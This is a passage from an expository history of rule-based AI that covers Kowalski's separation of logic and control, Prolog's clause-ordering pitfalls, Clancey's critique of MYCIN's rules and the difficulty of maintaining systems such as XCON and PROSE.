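Kowalski, in *Algorithm = Logic + Control* (1979), accepted that facts need control but thought the two should be kept separate. He wrote an algorithm as A = L + C, where the logic component L states the knowledge used to solve the problem and the control component C determines how the system uses it. Two algorithms that differ only in C give the same results, though one may be much faster. He suggested that Hewitt's argument for PLANNER, which people generally took as an argument against logic, could also support separating logic from control.

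In Kowalski's Fibonacci example, the logic is the definition that the first two numbers are both 1 and each later number is the sum of the two before it. A program can apply this definition backwards, finding a number by first finding the two before it. Done naively, this recomputes the same numbers many times, so finding number 30 (counting from 0) takes 2,692,537 procedure calls. Applying the definition forwards from the first two numbers gives the same answer, 1,346,269, with 29 additions.

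Kowalski claimed that separating a program's logic from its control benefits people as well as machines. In conventional languages, he wrote, nobody can change the control strategy without rewriting the entire program. He said that separating the logic also makes it easier to see what the program does and whether that is correct. He cited work on sorting and planning programs in which proofs of correctness became simpler because they could ignore the control, a benefit that an auditor would have good reason to want.

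Kowalski's sorting example is less encouraging. The clearest definition of a sorted list is a rearrangement of the original that is in order. Anyone can check that definition, but Kowalski says that none of the control strategies applied to it produces a reasonably efficient sorting program. A fast program needs different logic, such as that of quicksort, which takes the first element, divides the rest into smaller and larger ones, sorts both groups, and joins the results. This logic is also a set of true statements, but it reads more like a procedure, and a reader has to work out that it sorts the list.

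### The same facts in Prolog

Prolog provides a practical test of Kowalski's equation. Here is Winograd's fact about blocks again, with the sign `:-` meaning "if":

```
on(a, b).
on(b, c).
on(X, Y) :- on(X, Z), on(Z, Y).
```

Prolog tries the clauses from top to bottom and the conditions of a rule from left to right. Asked whether a is on c, it finds no matching fact and turns to the rule. It finds that a is on b and b is on c, and answers yes. If we move the rule to the top without changing any of the three statements, Prolog first looks for something that a is on. The first clause that might help is the same rule, which again requires something that a is on. Prolog never reaches the facts, and the program runs until it exhausts its memory.

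Even in the original order, the program cannot answer no. When asked whether c is on a, Prolog finds no matching fact, so it uses the rule and looks for something that c is on. No fact matches this either, so it uses the rule again, and this repeats forever. The logic is not at fault, because a forward-chaining engine given the same clauses in any order would add the fact that a is on c, find nothing more to add, and answer both questions correctly.

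The usual repair is to keep `on` for direct contact and define a second relation:

```
above(X, Y) :- on(X, Y).
above(X, Y) :- on(X, Z), above(Z, Y).
```

When asked whether c is above a, Prolog now finds that c is not on anything and returns no. But the programmer has rewritten the knowledge to suit the interpreter. Kowalski notes that programmers who know how the interpreter behaves can write their programs to get the behaviour they want. He also compares two ways of stating a planning problem and says that the one that is easier to understand is harder to run efficiently.

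None of these versions makes Prolog reach a false conclusion, so in that sense the equation still holds. But someone who read the first three clauses and expected the answer no would be wrong about what the program does. Kowalski's claim that control affects only efficiency holds for engines that eventually find every answer and then stop, which Prolog's does not always do. The claim also fails for the free-travel list whose engine stops at the first rule that applies, because the order of the rules is part of the policy.

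### Doubts on both sides

According to Reichgelt (1987), Drew McDermott's "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987) attacked a position held by McCarthy, Hayes and several others, including McDermott himself. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, describes its targets as the views that most reasoning is deductive and that logic is the proper theory of thinking, and largely agrees with the criticism. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, compared McDermott to disillusioned Communists who become fiercer anti-Communists than born conservatives, though he thought McDermott too reasonable to fit the comparison fully.

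If McDermott was right, Kowalski's division applies to fewer cases than it seems to. In the Fibonacci and sorting examples, the correct answers can be deduced from the definitions. But a doctor's diagnosis, or a guess about what a character in a story means, usually goes beyond what the known facts entail. In such cases an inspector could know every statement in the system and all their logical consequences, and still not know which conclusion the program would reach.

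A decade earlier, some proceduralists had already moved towards declarative knowledge. Goldstein and Papert describe HACKER, a program by Gerald Sussman that learned to build towers of blocks by correcting its own mistakes. Asked to put A on B and B on C, it put A on B first, then had to take A off because it could move B only when nothing was on top of it. HACKER detected that preparing for one goal had undone the other, and edited its procedure to reverse the order. It also recorded a comment that towers should be built from the bottom up. To find the mistake, it needed both the steps and a statement of what each step was for. Goldstein and Papert conclude that procedures are a basis for action, while statements about their purposes, requirements and effects are a basis for understanding them, "and especially for knowing how to debug or change them".

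## The view that readable rules still leave out the reasons

MYCIN's builders expected that its rules could also be used to teach medical students, because they contained what specialists knew in a form that people could read. William Clancey, who joined the project in January 1975, built a tutoring program called GUIDON on that assumption and had it running by early 1979. GUIDON's failures led him to conclude that rules can be readable and medically sound and still leave out much of what a person needs to understand them. This position doesn't fit neatly on either side of the declarative-procedural dispute.

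GUIDON did confirm part of the case for declarative form. Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, describes about 200 tutoring rules, which he kept separate from the medical ones. GUIDON could therefore discuss any case MYCIN could solve, whereas a conventional teaching program of the time needed new code for each case. Clancey also got a plausible lesson in another subject in about an hour, by replacing the medical rules with those of SACON, a program that gave advice on structural engineering.

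### A student gives a reasonable answer

The problem appeared in a session about a 34-year-old patient. GUIDON asked which organisms might be causing the infection. The student suggested *Neisseria meningitidis* and gave the patient's age as the reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for that conclusion. But MYCIN had a rule that linked ages 15 to 55 with *Neisseria*, so the program's own knowledge base gave the student's reasoning some support.

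The rule had other conditions that MYCIN had not yet settled, so MYCIN had drawn no conclusion about organisms, and GUIDON would have rejected any reason the student gave. GUIDON could not do better because the rule does not distinguish age, the condition that pointed to *Neisseria*, from the other conditions, which only controlled when MYCIN used the rule.

In another rule, age has a different function. If the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic, the cause may be *Diplococcus*. Alcoholism is what's linked to *Diplococcus*, and the age condition is there only to stop MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. A person with common sense can tell these two uses apart, but they look the same in the notation.

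MYCIN's knowledge also started too late in the diagnosis for a student. Clancey and Letsinger (1981) point out in *NEOMYCIN* that the program interpreted laboratory cultures from patients whose doctors already suspected meningitis. A student also has to learn to suspect the disease and order the culture.

### Two rules and what they omit

Clancey went through MYCIN's rules as a teacher who would have to defend them. One of his main examples was the steroids rule:

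```
Rule 543. If the infection that needs treatment is meningitis,
          and only circumstantial evidence is available,
          and the infection is bacterial,
          and the patient is receiving corticosteroids,
          then there is evidence that the organisms may be
          E. coli (0.4), Klebsiella pneumoniae (0.2)
          or Pseudomonas aeruginosa (0.1).
```

Circumstantial evidence here means the patient's history, as opposed to laboratory findings. The first three conditions give the context, and only the fourth contains the evidence that the rule is about. The rule doesn't state the medical reason, which is that steroids weaken the immune system, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection. It also doesn't state that all three organisms belong to one group, the gram-negative rods. MYCIN doesn't even record anywhere that *E. coli* is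 a bacterium.

Another MYCIN rule concludes the same three organisms from a low white blood cell count, again because such a patient has weakened defences. But neither rule states this reason, so someone who corrected the organisms in one would have no reminder to check the other.

Clancey had been puzzling since 1975 over a simpler rule, that MYCIN should not prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under 8. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled that he knew what all the words meant but could not understand why the rule was correct. The reason is partly chemical, because tetracycline binds to growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth, and partly social, because people don't want discoloured teeth.

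A doctor who knows this also knows when to break the rule. If a child has a life-threatening infection and no other drug is available, treating the infection matters much more than avoiding discoloured teeth. A reader who had only the rule might think that tetracycline was poisonous to children. Clancey's report also gives the age as 8, while his later articles give it as 7. The rule doesn't help a reader decide which is right, just as the free-travel rules didn't explain the number 66.

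Clancey sorted what was missing into strategy, structure and support:

| Kind of knowledge | Steroids rule | Tetracycline rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategy**: a plan for what to consider and when | Look for factors that widen the range of possible causes | Check for reasons against a drug before prescribing it |
| **Structure**: the categories through which a strategy finds the relevant rules | Steroids are one of several things that weaken a patient's defences; gram-negative rods are an unusual cause of bacterial meningitis | Age, like pregnancy, is a fact about the patient that can rule out a drug |
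| **Support**: the justification for the rule | Steroids weaken the immune response to bacteria that normally live in the body | The drug discolours growing teeth, and people dislike that |

### A trace is not a justification

MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands could show that the program had used a rule, but not why the rule was correct. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, sums up the problem with MYCIN's approach as "shallow rules give shallow explanations". He illustrates the gap with a car-diagnosis program that attributes a dead engine to a clogged fuel filter. A trace shows that the engine spluttered and that the program has a rule linking spluttering to the filter. A justification is that a clogged filter stops petrol from reaching the carburettor. An explanation of strategy would be that the program checked the fuel system before the other engine systems because the symptoms suggested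 a fuel problem.

Shortliffe, who designed MYCIN, came to a similar view. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, which he wrote with Wallis, gives the example of a user who asks whether MYCIN treats a *Pseudomonas* infection of the blood with the antibiotic carbenicillin. The program says yes and lists combinations of carbenicillin with a second drug as its first choices. It doesn't mention that the two drugs are combined because they work better together than separately.

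Some rules need little justification. Clancey's example is the rule that a male patient is not pregnant, which can be justified simply as a fact about the world. Other rules follow from definitions or from the identifying features of a class of organisms. Causal rules are harder to justify because their explanations have no natural stopping point. Clancey's explanation of the tetracycline rule quickly leads to the theory of chemical bonds. People are satisfied when an explanation reaches something they already accept, such as the fact that a drug has an unwanted effect on the body. The right depth therefore depends on the reader. In the program that Wallis and Shortliffe built, users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10, and the program left out steps that were too simple or too detailed for them.

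Clancey found that experts often did not have these reasons in mind. When he asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, they often could not, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly had not consciously reasoned it through before. A justification can also be useful even if it is false. Medical students learned to connect low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Research has discredited that explanation, but it is still a good way to remember the rule.

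### Two kinds of order

MYCIN checks a rule's conditions from first to last, so their order determines what it investigates first. About 40 rules begin with the same three conditions as the steroids rule, so MYCIN establishes that the patient has meningitis, then that it is bacterial, and only then considers particular bacteria. Going from the general to the specific is a sensible strategy that teachers explain to students, but in MYCIN it is only implicit in how the authors ordered the conditions.

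The procedure is even plainer in the rule that starts a consultation. Its conditions are to gather information about cultures, determine whether the organisms need treatment, and consider what else treatment should cover. Its conclusion is to determine the best therapy. Clancey called this "a procedure, not a logical conjunction".

The order of the rules, by contrast, is arbitrary. When several rules bear on the same goal, MYCIN tries them in numerical order, which reflects only when people entered them. In one consultation, it asked whether the patient was an alcoholic, which bears on *Diplococcus*. It then asked three questions that bear on *Haemophilus influenzae* before returning to *Diplococcus* by asking whether the patient's spleen had been removed. A student couldn't work out the doctor's reasoning from that sequence, because the sequence doesn't reflect it.

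MYCIN considers meningitis before bacteria for a good reason, but the program cannot explain that reason to a user who asks. It considers alcoholism before steroids only because rule 535 has a lower number than rule 543. A reader cannot tell from the rules which orderings have a reason behind them and which are arbitrary.

A few rules don't make sense as statements about patients. According to one, if the program has not established whether an organism needs oxygen, and the culture is more than two days old, there is evidence that the organism belongs to one of two types that can grow in oxygen. Read literally, this makes a bacterium's biology depend on what has been established about it. MYCIN tries the rule only after all the ordinary rules on the same question, which makes it a sensible fallback for considering slow-growing organisms when nothing has grown yet. The rule is written as a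 fact, but by the standard of use-free expression it is part of a procedure.

### Changing someone else's rules

Clancey also reported that people other than the original authors found MYCIN's rules difficult to modify, which contradicts one of the main advantages that advocates of declarative form had claimed. His evidence was what he had observed in years of working on the system. When he reconfigured the rules, he had to consult the authors for many hours to find out what the conditions were for. He did not time people making changes, count their errors, or compare MYCIN with a conventional program.

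Clancey's examples make this view plausible. One rule contains a table of five ranges for the protein level in the spinal fluid and, for each range, degrees of belief for or against various types of meningitis. The expert behind the rule could summarize it by saying that low protein suggests a virus and high protein suggests bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis. The knowledge base does not contain this summary, and Clancey asks readers to imagine a physician new to MYCIN trying to change the table without it.

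The rules' numbers also have a meaning that isn't written down. Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the strength of a causal rule reflects both how closely the symptom and the cause go together and how important it is to consider the diagnosis when choosing treatment. A careful newcomer who changed the 0.4 for *E. coli* to match hospital statistics might therefore remove extra weight that the rule's author had added because missing the infection would be dangerous.

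The meanings of terms also drifted, with "significance" coming to cover both evidence of an infection and the absence of contamination in a culture. This did not harm MYCIN's answers as long as each author knew what effect a rule would have, but as the term became vaguer, it became harder for anyone else to use correctly.

### Stating the strategy separately

Clancey's remedy for the hidden strategy was NEOMYCIN, a reorganised and extended version of MYCIN. It separates facts about diseases from a general procedure for diagnosis. The facts include a classification of diseases, rules about causes, and common-sense rules like those that stop a program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. The procedure consists of metarules, which are rules about how to use other rules.

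MYCIN already had some metarules, but these mixed strategy with medical knowledge. For a pelvic abscess, one directed the program to try rules mentioning one group of bacteria before rules mentioning another. The principle behind this order, to consider common causes first, was nowhere in the system. NEOMYCIN's metarules contain no medical terms. One applies when two candidate diseases differ in some feature, such as how fast they progress, and directs the program to ask a question that will distinguish between them.

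Many of these principles came from Tim Beckett, a physician known at Stanford as a good teacher, whose classes Clancey and Letsinger recorded. Beckett advised students to ask general questions early and to think of serious causes as well as common ones, often without naming a particular disease.

MYCIN's treatment of circumstantial evidence shows how such a separation can save work. Doctors consider a patient's history even when they have laboratory results, but they give it less weight. MYCIN had no rule stating this principle. For each piece of history, it had a stronger rule for patients without laboratory evidence and a weaker one for patients with it. According to Clancey and Letsinger, there were 40 such pairs. Changing how MYCIN weighed a patient's history could therefore mean finding and editing up to 80 rules, with no stated principle to show what they had in common. NEOMYCIN separates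 the rules for weighing evidence from the links between findings and diseases.

NEOMYCIN could explain its strategy, which MYCIN could not. If a user asked the reason for a question about recent hospital stays, the program could respond that it was completing the picture by looking into the patient's medical history. However, the version that Clancey and Letsinger describe generally had only one or two rules for establishing each disease, so it demonstrated a design rather than medical skill. NEOMYCIN also largely left out support, the knowledge that justifies the rules, which Clancey called a "bottomless pit".

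Some of NEOMYCIN's strategy was still implicit in the order of its metarules. It considered alternatives to a disease before subtypes of it only because someone had put the metarules in that sequence. Clancey and his colleague Conrad Bock also rewrote the interpreter, the program that applies the metarules, as logical rules. The new version was about ten times slower and, in Clancey's words, "too obscure to read or maintain", so they went back to the original. For the interpreter, procedural code was easier to understand, as the proceduralists would have predicted.

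### Deriving a program from its reasons

In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, William Swartout of MIT argues that a program's code leaves out the knowledge that justifies it, because builders need that knowledge only while writing the program. Translating the code into English can therefore show what the program does but not why that is reasonable. A programmer can add explanations as stored text, but these, like comments, can go out of date.

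Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, took a different approach, which was to have a computer write the advisory program and record its reasons as it did so. His example was digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to a dangerous one. An existing program, the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, reduced the dose for patients with too much calcium or too little potassium in their blood. A trace of that program would show that the calcium was high and that the dose went down. XPLAIN started instead from facts about the body and a general principle of treatment, which in simplified form were:

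```
Facts
  High calcium causes increased automaticity.
  Low potassium causes increased automaticity.
  Digitalis causes increased automaticity.
  Increased automaticity can cause ventricular fibrillation.

Principle
  Goal:        anticipate drug toxicity.
  Applies if:  a finding causes something dangerous
               that the drug also causes.
  Method:      if the patient has the finding, reduce the dose.
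```

Automaticity is the tendency of heart cells to fire on their own, and ventricular fibrillation is a chaotic and often fatal heart rhythm. To anticipate toxicity, XPLAIN's program writer searches for facts that fit the principle. High calcium fits because it increases automaticity, as digitalis does, so the program writer produces a step that checks the patient's calcium level and reduces the dose if the level is high. Low potassium fits in the same way, so the program writer produces a second check. It records the principle and facts behind each check.

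If a doctor asks why the finished program asks for the calcium level, the program can use that record to explain that high calcium and digitalis both increase automaticity, which can lead to fibrillation. This is the real reason for the step, which exists only because of that reasoning. The explanation also suggests what to question, since a doctor who doubts that calcium has this effect can dispute that fact, and one who would rather monitor the patient than lower the dose can dispute the principle.

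However, a program and its explanation can agree and both be wrong. If the fact about calcium were wrong, XPLAIN would write a faulty check and give a fluent justification for it. Its explanations are also limited to the facts in its model, and those listed here don't include why calcium increases automaticity.

Robert Neches, Swartout and Johanna Moore (1985) extended this approach in the Explainable Expert Systems project, which they described in *Enhanced Maintenance and Explanation of Expert Systems through Explicit Models of Their Development*. They wanted to record more of the knowledge that goes into a design, such as definitions of terms and trade-offs between methods. They also expected maintenance to become easier, because people would change the facts and principles and the computer would rewrite the program. In the digitalis example, someone who learned of another condition that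 increases automaticity would add one fact, and the computer should then include a check for that condition.

XPLAIN had shown that a computer could derive advisory code from such a model and justify it to a user. Easier maintenance was still only expected, and Neches and colleagues note that nobody had explored XPLAIN's promise for extension in depth. Southwick later cited Neches when listing greatly simplified maintenance as one of the system's advantages, which makes the benefit sound better established than it was.

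### Clancey's second thoughts

In 1993, Clancey still thought the distinction between strategy, structure and support held up, but he had changed his mind about what a justification is. He had originally thought of support as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. He now called it a design rationale, an account of why people built the system one way and not another. People can construct any number of rationales for or against a rule, before or after writing it, and which ones seem convincing may depend on the circumstances. He thought a good rationale should record what was wrong with the previous version in use.

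For an auditor, a written justification is therefore evidence of what the designers thought, not proof that the rule is right. In the case of the tetracycline rule, an auditor can check that the drug discolours teeth, but whether this justifies withholding it is a judgement, and the answer changes when a child's life is at risk.

Clancey also came to believe that whether people can see how a program works depends on what they already know and do, not just on the program. He had once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but later thought it would have been more accurate to call it the team's representation of what three doctors knew. He wrote that if he could start again, he would give students MYCIN before building any tutor and challenge them to find cases that defeated it.

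### A correction or a refutation?

Clancey's analysis refutes the strong claim that an inspector can get every answer from the facts and rules alone. MYCIN's rules were about as readable as anyone could ask, but they did not contain the reason for the tetracycline rule or distinguish meaningful order from arbitrary order. The analysis also shows that a statement written for one purpose may not serve another, as in the case of the student who suggested *Neisseria*.

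Clancey's criticism does not refute the weak claim, because he never compared MYCIN with an equally careful procedural program. Much of what he criticised was procedure hidden inside rules, which advocates of declarative form can fairly say they had warned against. Both repairs also follow their advice to write down more of the knowledge and keep it separate from the code. But removing all the procedure from MYCIN's rules would not have added the missing justifications, such as the reason for the tetracycline rule.

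The analysis offers some support for the weak claim. Clancey could find 40 rules with the same three opening conditions because all the rules were written in one readable format. He credited that uniformity with making MYCIN quick to build and test, and treated the rules as a store of expertise from which others could design something better. He also thought the better design would require more of experts, who would have to classify their knowledge as well as state it and may need a lot of help.

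## Can rules be changed one at a time?

Clancey found that people other than the authors had trouble modifying MYCIN's rules, largely because the rules did not contain their reasons. But even someone who knows all the reasons can have trouble, because rules affect one another through the facts they share. Rule 3 of the free-travel system, for example, gives free travel to people in a qualifying group who do not live abroad. Suppose the office starts using the same knowledge base to offer home alarms as well:

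```
Rule 4. If a person belongs to a qualifying group
        and lives alone, offer that person a home alarm.
```

When somebody wrote rule 4, everyone in a qualifying group was either 66 or over or registered disabled. The government then extends free travel to people who are unfit to drive, so a second person adds a rule:

```
Rule 5. If a doctor certifies a person as unfit to drive
        for at least 12 months,
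        that person belongs to a qualifying group.
```

Sean is 25, lives alone in Galway and cannot drive for a year after a seizure. Before the change he got neither a pass nor an alarm. Now he gets free travel under rule 3, which is correct, but he is also offered an alarm under rule 4, which nobody intended. The person who added rule 5 had no obvious reason to read rule 4, because rule 5 doesn't mention alarms.

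Advocates of declarative form see an advantage in using one statement for several purposes, but here the mistake spread through a shared statement. If the office had separate routines for passes and alarms, changing one would not have affected the other, although raising the age limit would have meant changing both. Whoever wrote rule 4 could have defined a separate group for alarms, but would have had to foresee that the meaning of "qualifying group" would change.

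Five rules make only ten pairs, so anyone can check them all. XCON, a rule-based program that configured computers, eventually had 6,200 rules, which make about 19.2 million pairs. Many of those pairs presumably don't interact, but a maintainer needs some way to find the ones that do.

### How XCON grew

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let its customers choose from so many options that most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. XCON, originally called R1, took a customer's order, added any missing parts and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together.

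DEC had already failed three times to automate this job. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) attributes those failures partly to conventional programming, which made it hard to understand how the pieces of a program interacted and to add knowledge as people gained it. But the fourth attempt had other advantages. *The Formative Years* (John McDermott, 1981) explains that a DEC engineer had broken the task into smaller ones before McDermott's team at Carnegie Mellon University began. The team also started with the VAX-11/780, which was simpler to configure than DEC's older PDP-11 machines. McDermott thought that if they had started with the PDP-11, DEC would probably never have adopted the program.

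| Date | Rules | State of the program |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | A prototype that could configure simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Many special cases added after experts had reviewed its mistakes |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten from scratch |
| December 1980 | 850 | New abilities, and knowledge that users had found missing |
| 1984 | 2,500 | In use for all VAX-11 systems made in the United States |
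| 1986 | 3,500 | Extended to the PDP-11 family |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changing every year |

The early additions went much as McCarthy had hoped. In 1980 a factory manager complained that the program always added missing parts to incomplete orders. The factory needed to know what it could assemble without those parts while it contacted the customer. The team added about 50 rules so that the program would configure such orders a second time without the missing parts. Another 100 rules let it follow special instructions for particular customers. According to McDermott, both additions required "virtually no change to the rules already there".

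But the rules had also become harder to read. When McDermott's team moved the program to a newer version of its rule language, they could have translated the rules in a few weeks, but they spent four person-months rewriting them and reduced the number from 750 to 500. They removed about 100 rules that tested whether a task was complete, because these tests turned out to be unnecessary. A better way of describing components made another 50 redundant. The team cut about 150 more by removing repetition, replacing several special rules with one general rule, and simplifying the program's strategy. They also added about 50 rules, half of them to replace two routines written in Lisp. Experts had wrongly assured the team that it knew everything relevant to those two subtasks.

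McDermott concluded that the program had to grow a little at a time, because experts remembered special cases only when they saw it make mistakes. This growth was likely to make the knowledge convoluted and harder for maintainers to follow. A team could therefore add rules one at a time for a while, but then had to reorganise the whole set to keep it understandable.

Maintaining the rules also took more training than McCarthy's phrase "merely by making statements" suggests. According to Polit's *R1 And Beyond* (1984), DEC's own staff needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over. DEC later trained maintainers of expert systems through a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

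### What made XCON hard to change

*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that by 1987 XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming increasingly hard to change. Changing half of 6,200 rules a year means changing about 60 a week.

Any program that configured DEC's computers would have needed most of that work, because DEC kept bringing out new products. Bobrow and colleagues report that, of the rules added by 1986, a little under 40% made major refinements to existing knowledge, about 10% made minor ones, about 35% dealt with new types of computer, and the remaining 15% extended the task to include jobs such as laying out cables. They describe maintenance as still expensive but well worth the cost. The earlier attempts had failed, so DEC had no conventional program whose maintenance costs it could compare with XCON's.

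Some of the difficulty did come from the way the rules worked, though. Here is one of McDermott's examples, slightly shortened:

```
If the current task is putting modules in the backplanes of a box,
and the program has chosen a module to try,
and that module is a multiplexer terminal interface,
and it has no panel space yet,
and a backplane of the right type has enough free slots,
then switch to the task of checking panel space for a multiplexer.
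```

This rule is control knowledge, and it makes sense only to a reader who knows how the program divides up its work. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call maintaining XCON a "nightmare". They say that large rule-based systems are hard to understand and modify partly because nobody has properly specified each rule's function.

The inference engine's way of choosing between rules also meant that an author could handle an exception by adding a rule, without editing the general one. If two rules applied, and one matched everything the other matched plus something more, the engine fired the more specific one first, which often left the general rule with nothing to do.

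But a new rule could also change the results of other rules. Suppose a cabinet has room for one more unit, and the program places disk drives before tape drives. The disk drive takes the space, so the program adds a second cabinet for the tape drive. Someone then adds a rule that a heavy disk drive goes in a floor-standing cabinet if the order includes one. This rule fires in place of the general one, so the tape drive gets the free space and the program no longer adds a second cabinet. Tape drives don't appear in the new rule, so a maintainer looking into the missing cabinet might not think to read a rule about heavy disks.

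DEC responded with a new rule-based language, RIME, and began writing XCON's successor in it. In *RIME*, Bachant (1988) presented the language as preliminary work towards a tool for acquiring knowledge. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) report in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that DEC's product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain. As part of this change, the developers divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise in some of the products.

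Soloway and colleagues compared XCON with this successor while DEC was still writing the successor, so they could assess only its potential for easier maintenance. XCON had also been easy to extend when it was new, and the comparison could not show how easy the successor would be to maintain after several years and thousands of changes.

### A configurer without control knowledge

A fairer test of declarative form would use statements that do not tell the program what to do next. PROSE, a program that Wright and colleagues built at AT&T, comes close to this. It configured telephone switching equipment from a knowledge base that they describe as purely declarative.

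One type of shelf, for example, has seven slots that hold both signal cards and monitoring cards. The knowledge base limits the number of signal cards to seven minus the number of monitoring cards. This limit applies in whatever order the program considers the cards, and PROSE can use it both to design shelves and to check designs that customers submit. If a shelf has two monitoring cards, PROSE includes at most five signal cards in its own design and rejects a customer's design that has six.

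C-Classic, the language AT&T used to write these statements, also checked them for consistency. It often caught contradictions when developers compiled the knowledge base, and others during testing. Wright and colleagues say these checks made the system much easier to maintain. They also found that product experts could easily understand the statements with a little help. Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as DEC's, so PROSE faced similar pressure to keep up. But the claims about maintenance and readability are the builders' own impressions, and they do not report how long changes took or how many errors people made.

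A consistency check would not have prevented the mistake about home alarms, because offering Sean an alarm contradicts nothing in the knowledge base. C-Classic also had no general way to express "or" or "not", which helped keep its reasoning fast. Wright and colleagues say this limit caused them no major problems, but a subject with many exceptions might need both.

### One cockpit display, two programs

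*Traditional Versus Rule-Based Programming Techniques* (Ricks and Abbott, 1987), from NASA's Langley Research Center, directly compares two programs that did the same job of controlling optional information on an aircraft's cockpit displays. The pointer for the reference altitude, for example, appeared only if the aircraft was climbing, the control mode was automatic vertical path, the navigation path was valid and switch 2 was on. The conventional program expressed these conditions as nested if-then-else statements. The other program kept them as separate rules, which an inference engine applied.

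Ricks and Abbott measured efficiency by counting the steps each program needed to establish that an item should appear. For K conditions, the conventional program needed K tests, while the rule-based program needed 4K + 2 steps: 2K tests, 2K + 1 retrievals from the rule base and one function call. With five conditions, that is 5 steps against 22. The gap grew when the conditions excluded one another, as flight phases do. If the aircraft was in the first of five phases, the conventional program could skip the other four tests after the first, but the rule-based program still needed 22 steps.

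Ricks and Abbott judged the rule-based program much easier to change than the conventional one. To add a display rule to it, a programmer typed a command, the name of the display and the conditions, and a utility program put the rule in the right place. In the conventional program, the programmer had to search the nested statements for conditions that the new rule shared with old ones, then insert the remaining conditions at the right depth. Adding a separate if-then statement would have been easy, but it would have made the program less efficient.

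This part of the comparison is weaker evidence than the step counts. Ricks and Abbott reached their judgement by listing what each kind of change involved, without timing programmers or counting their mistakes. They also built an editing utility for the rules but not for the conventional program, because a utility for the program would have to "intelligently interpret" an entire programming language, whereas all the rules had the same simple format. A uniform format that makes such tools easy to build is a real advantage, but the comparison was between rules with a good editor and code without one.

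The task also lacked most of the difficulty that XCON's maintainers faced, because each rule mapped the aircraft's state directly to a display decision that no other rule used. Even so, the utility could list the rules but could not show how a change would affect the whole decision tree.

Ricks and Abbott found that neither program had an advantage in standard software testing, but they thought developers could benefit from checking rules before the inference engine was finished. They easily added commands to the rule-based program to show the rules for a display or explain why it was on. To do the same in the conventional program, they would have had to write every rule a second time and keep the two copies consistent.

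### The case against rules

By the early 1990s some writers had concluded that rules were the wrong choice for large systems. Li (1991) argued in *What's so bad about rule-based programming?* that rule-based systems were inherently unmaintainable, untestable and unreliable. Li offered this as an explanation of why industry had deployed so few large expert systems.

XCON is a counterexample to the strongest version of this claim, since DEC maintained it for years and found it worth the cost. Testing it was harder. In late 1979, six experts checked its output on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Yet between May and December 1980, the factories filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. McDermott says the reports were spread fairly evenly over five causes, only two of which were wrong or missing configuration knowledge. The others were wrong component data, input errors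 and confusion by the person reporting. McDermott's explanation was that the program had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. The same would be true of a conventional program doing this job, so XCON's record does not show that rules are unusually hard to test.

*Expert Systems Implementation*, a 1992 paper based on four years of research, similarly concluded that rule-based programming, with a few exceptions, was "simply not working in practice". It recommended object-oriented programming instead, which keeps data together with the procedures that act on them. A disk-drive object, for example, might contain the drive's size and a routine for finding it a place. The paper said that objects could solve many of the same problems and make systems easier to understand and maintain. If so, that would partly favour the proceduralists, because much of the knowledge in an object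 is in its procedures.

Yen and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both. In their system, a rule's action is a named operation, and separate methods describe how to carry it out. One rule might call the operation "display status" whenever the driver's door of a car opens. One method for that operation warns about low tyre pressure and another about low brake fluid. The programmer also states how the program should choose between methods. Here it runs all those that apply, so the driver sees both warnings. Someone who wants to add a battery warning can see where to put it and what will happen when several faults occur together. Yen and colleagues show the benefits only on small examples, but their design addresses the complaint that a reader can't tell what each rule is for or which one will fire.

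### Finding what a new rule can affect

NASA had a similar problem with an expert system that turned astronomers' proposals for observing with the Hubble Space Telescope into the details planners needed. The system went into operation in December 1985, and eight months later its main designer handed it over to a colleague who knew little about it. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes how such a newcomer could tell which existing rules a change might affect.

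Their method draws an arrow from one rule to another if the first can create a fact that the second checks for. One Hubble rule records that two exposures running in parallel might be merged. Another deletes that record if the first exposure is only for locating the target. An arrow therefore goes from the first rule to the second. A program could draw all the arrows by comparing the rules' patterns.

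A new rule that adds a fact can directly affect every rule that looks for that fact. A new rule that deletes a fact can stop every other rule that uses it from firing. In the free-travel office, this method would have drawn arrows from rule 5 to rules 3 and 4. Whoever added rule 5 would have seen that it was connected to home alarms, which a consistency check would not have revealed.

Lindenmayer and colleagues also proposed measuring a rule base's coupling, or how closely its rules are connected, by dividing the number of arrows by n², where n is the number of rules. A value of 1 means that every rule can affect every other, and a value near 0 means that most changes have only local effects.

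This measure can miss how a change affects other rules, which is what a maintainer most needs to know. In one of their diagrams, rule R1 feeds two rules and R6 feeds three, with one rule in common. Taken alone, these six rules have five arrows, so the coupling is 5/36, or 0.14. Adding a rule that deletes the facts from R1 and R6 adds two arrows, which makes the coupling 7/49, still 0.14, even though the new rule could stop any of the four rules they feed from firing. A list of the affected rules is therefore more useful than the ratio.

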